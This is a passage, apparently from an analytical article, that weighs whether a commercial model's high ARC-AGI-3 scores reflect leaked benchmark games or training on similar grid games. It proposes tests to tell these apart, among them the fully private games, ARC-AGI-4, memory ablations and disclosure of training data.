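Now that the 2026 competition is over, the foundation could also use the 55 fully private games. Running a frozen commercial model on them would expose the games but give a direct check for a leak, because no commercial model should have received their frames. If GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the semi-private games and 70% on equally difficult private ones, a leak would become a serious possibility. Equal scores would not rule out the lookalike explanation, since both sets use the same format.

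ARC-AGI-4 may provide a further test. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch it in early 2027 and wants it to measure the invention of new ideas. Models released before then can't have trained on its public examples. But they might score badly because invention is a different and harder skill, so a low score would be weak evidence about how they learned the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games.

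Two cheaper experiments would help separate the effect of memory from other factors. Running GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private games with the adapter would replace the rough estimate of 30% with a measurement. Turning on preserved reasoning and compaction one at a time would show which of them a model needs.

OpenAI could resolve more of the uncertainty than anyone else by disclosing whether Astra's training included grid games, how many, and how closely they resembled ARC-AGI-3. Better still, it could train two smaller models, one with those games and one without, and report both scores on the hidden set.
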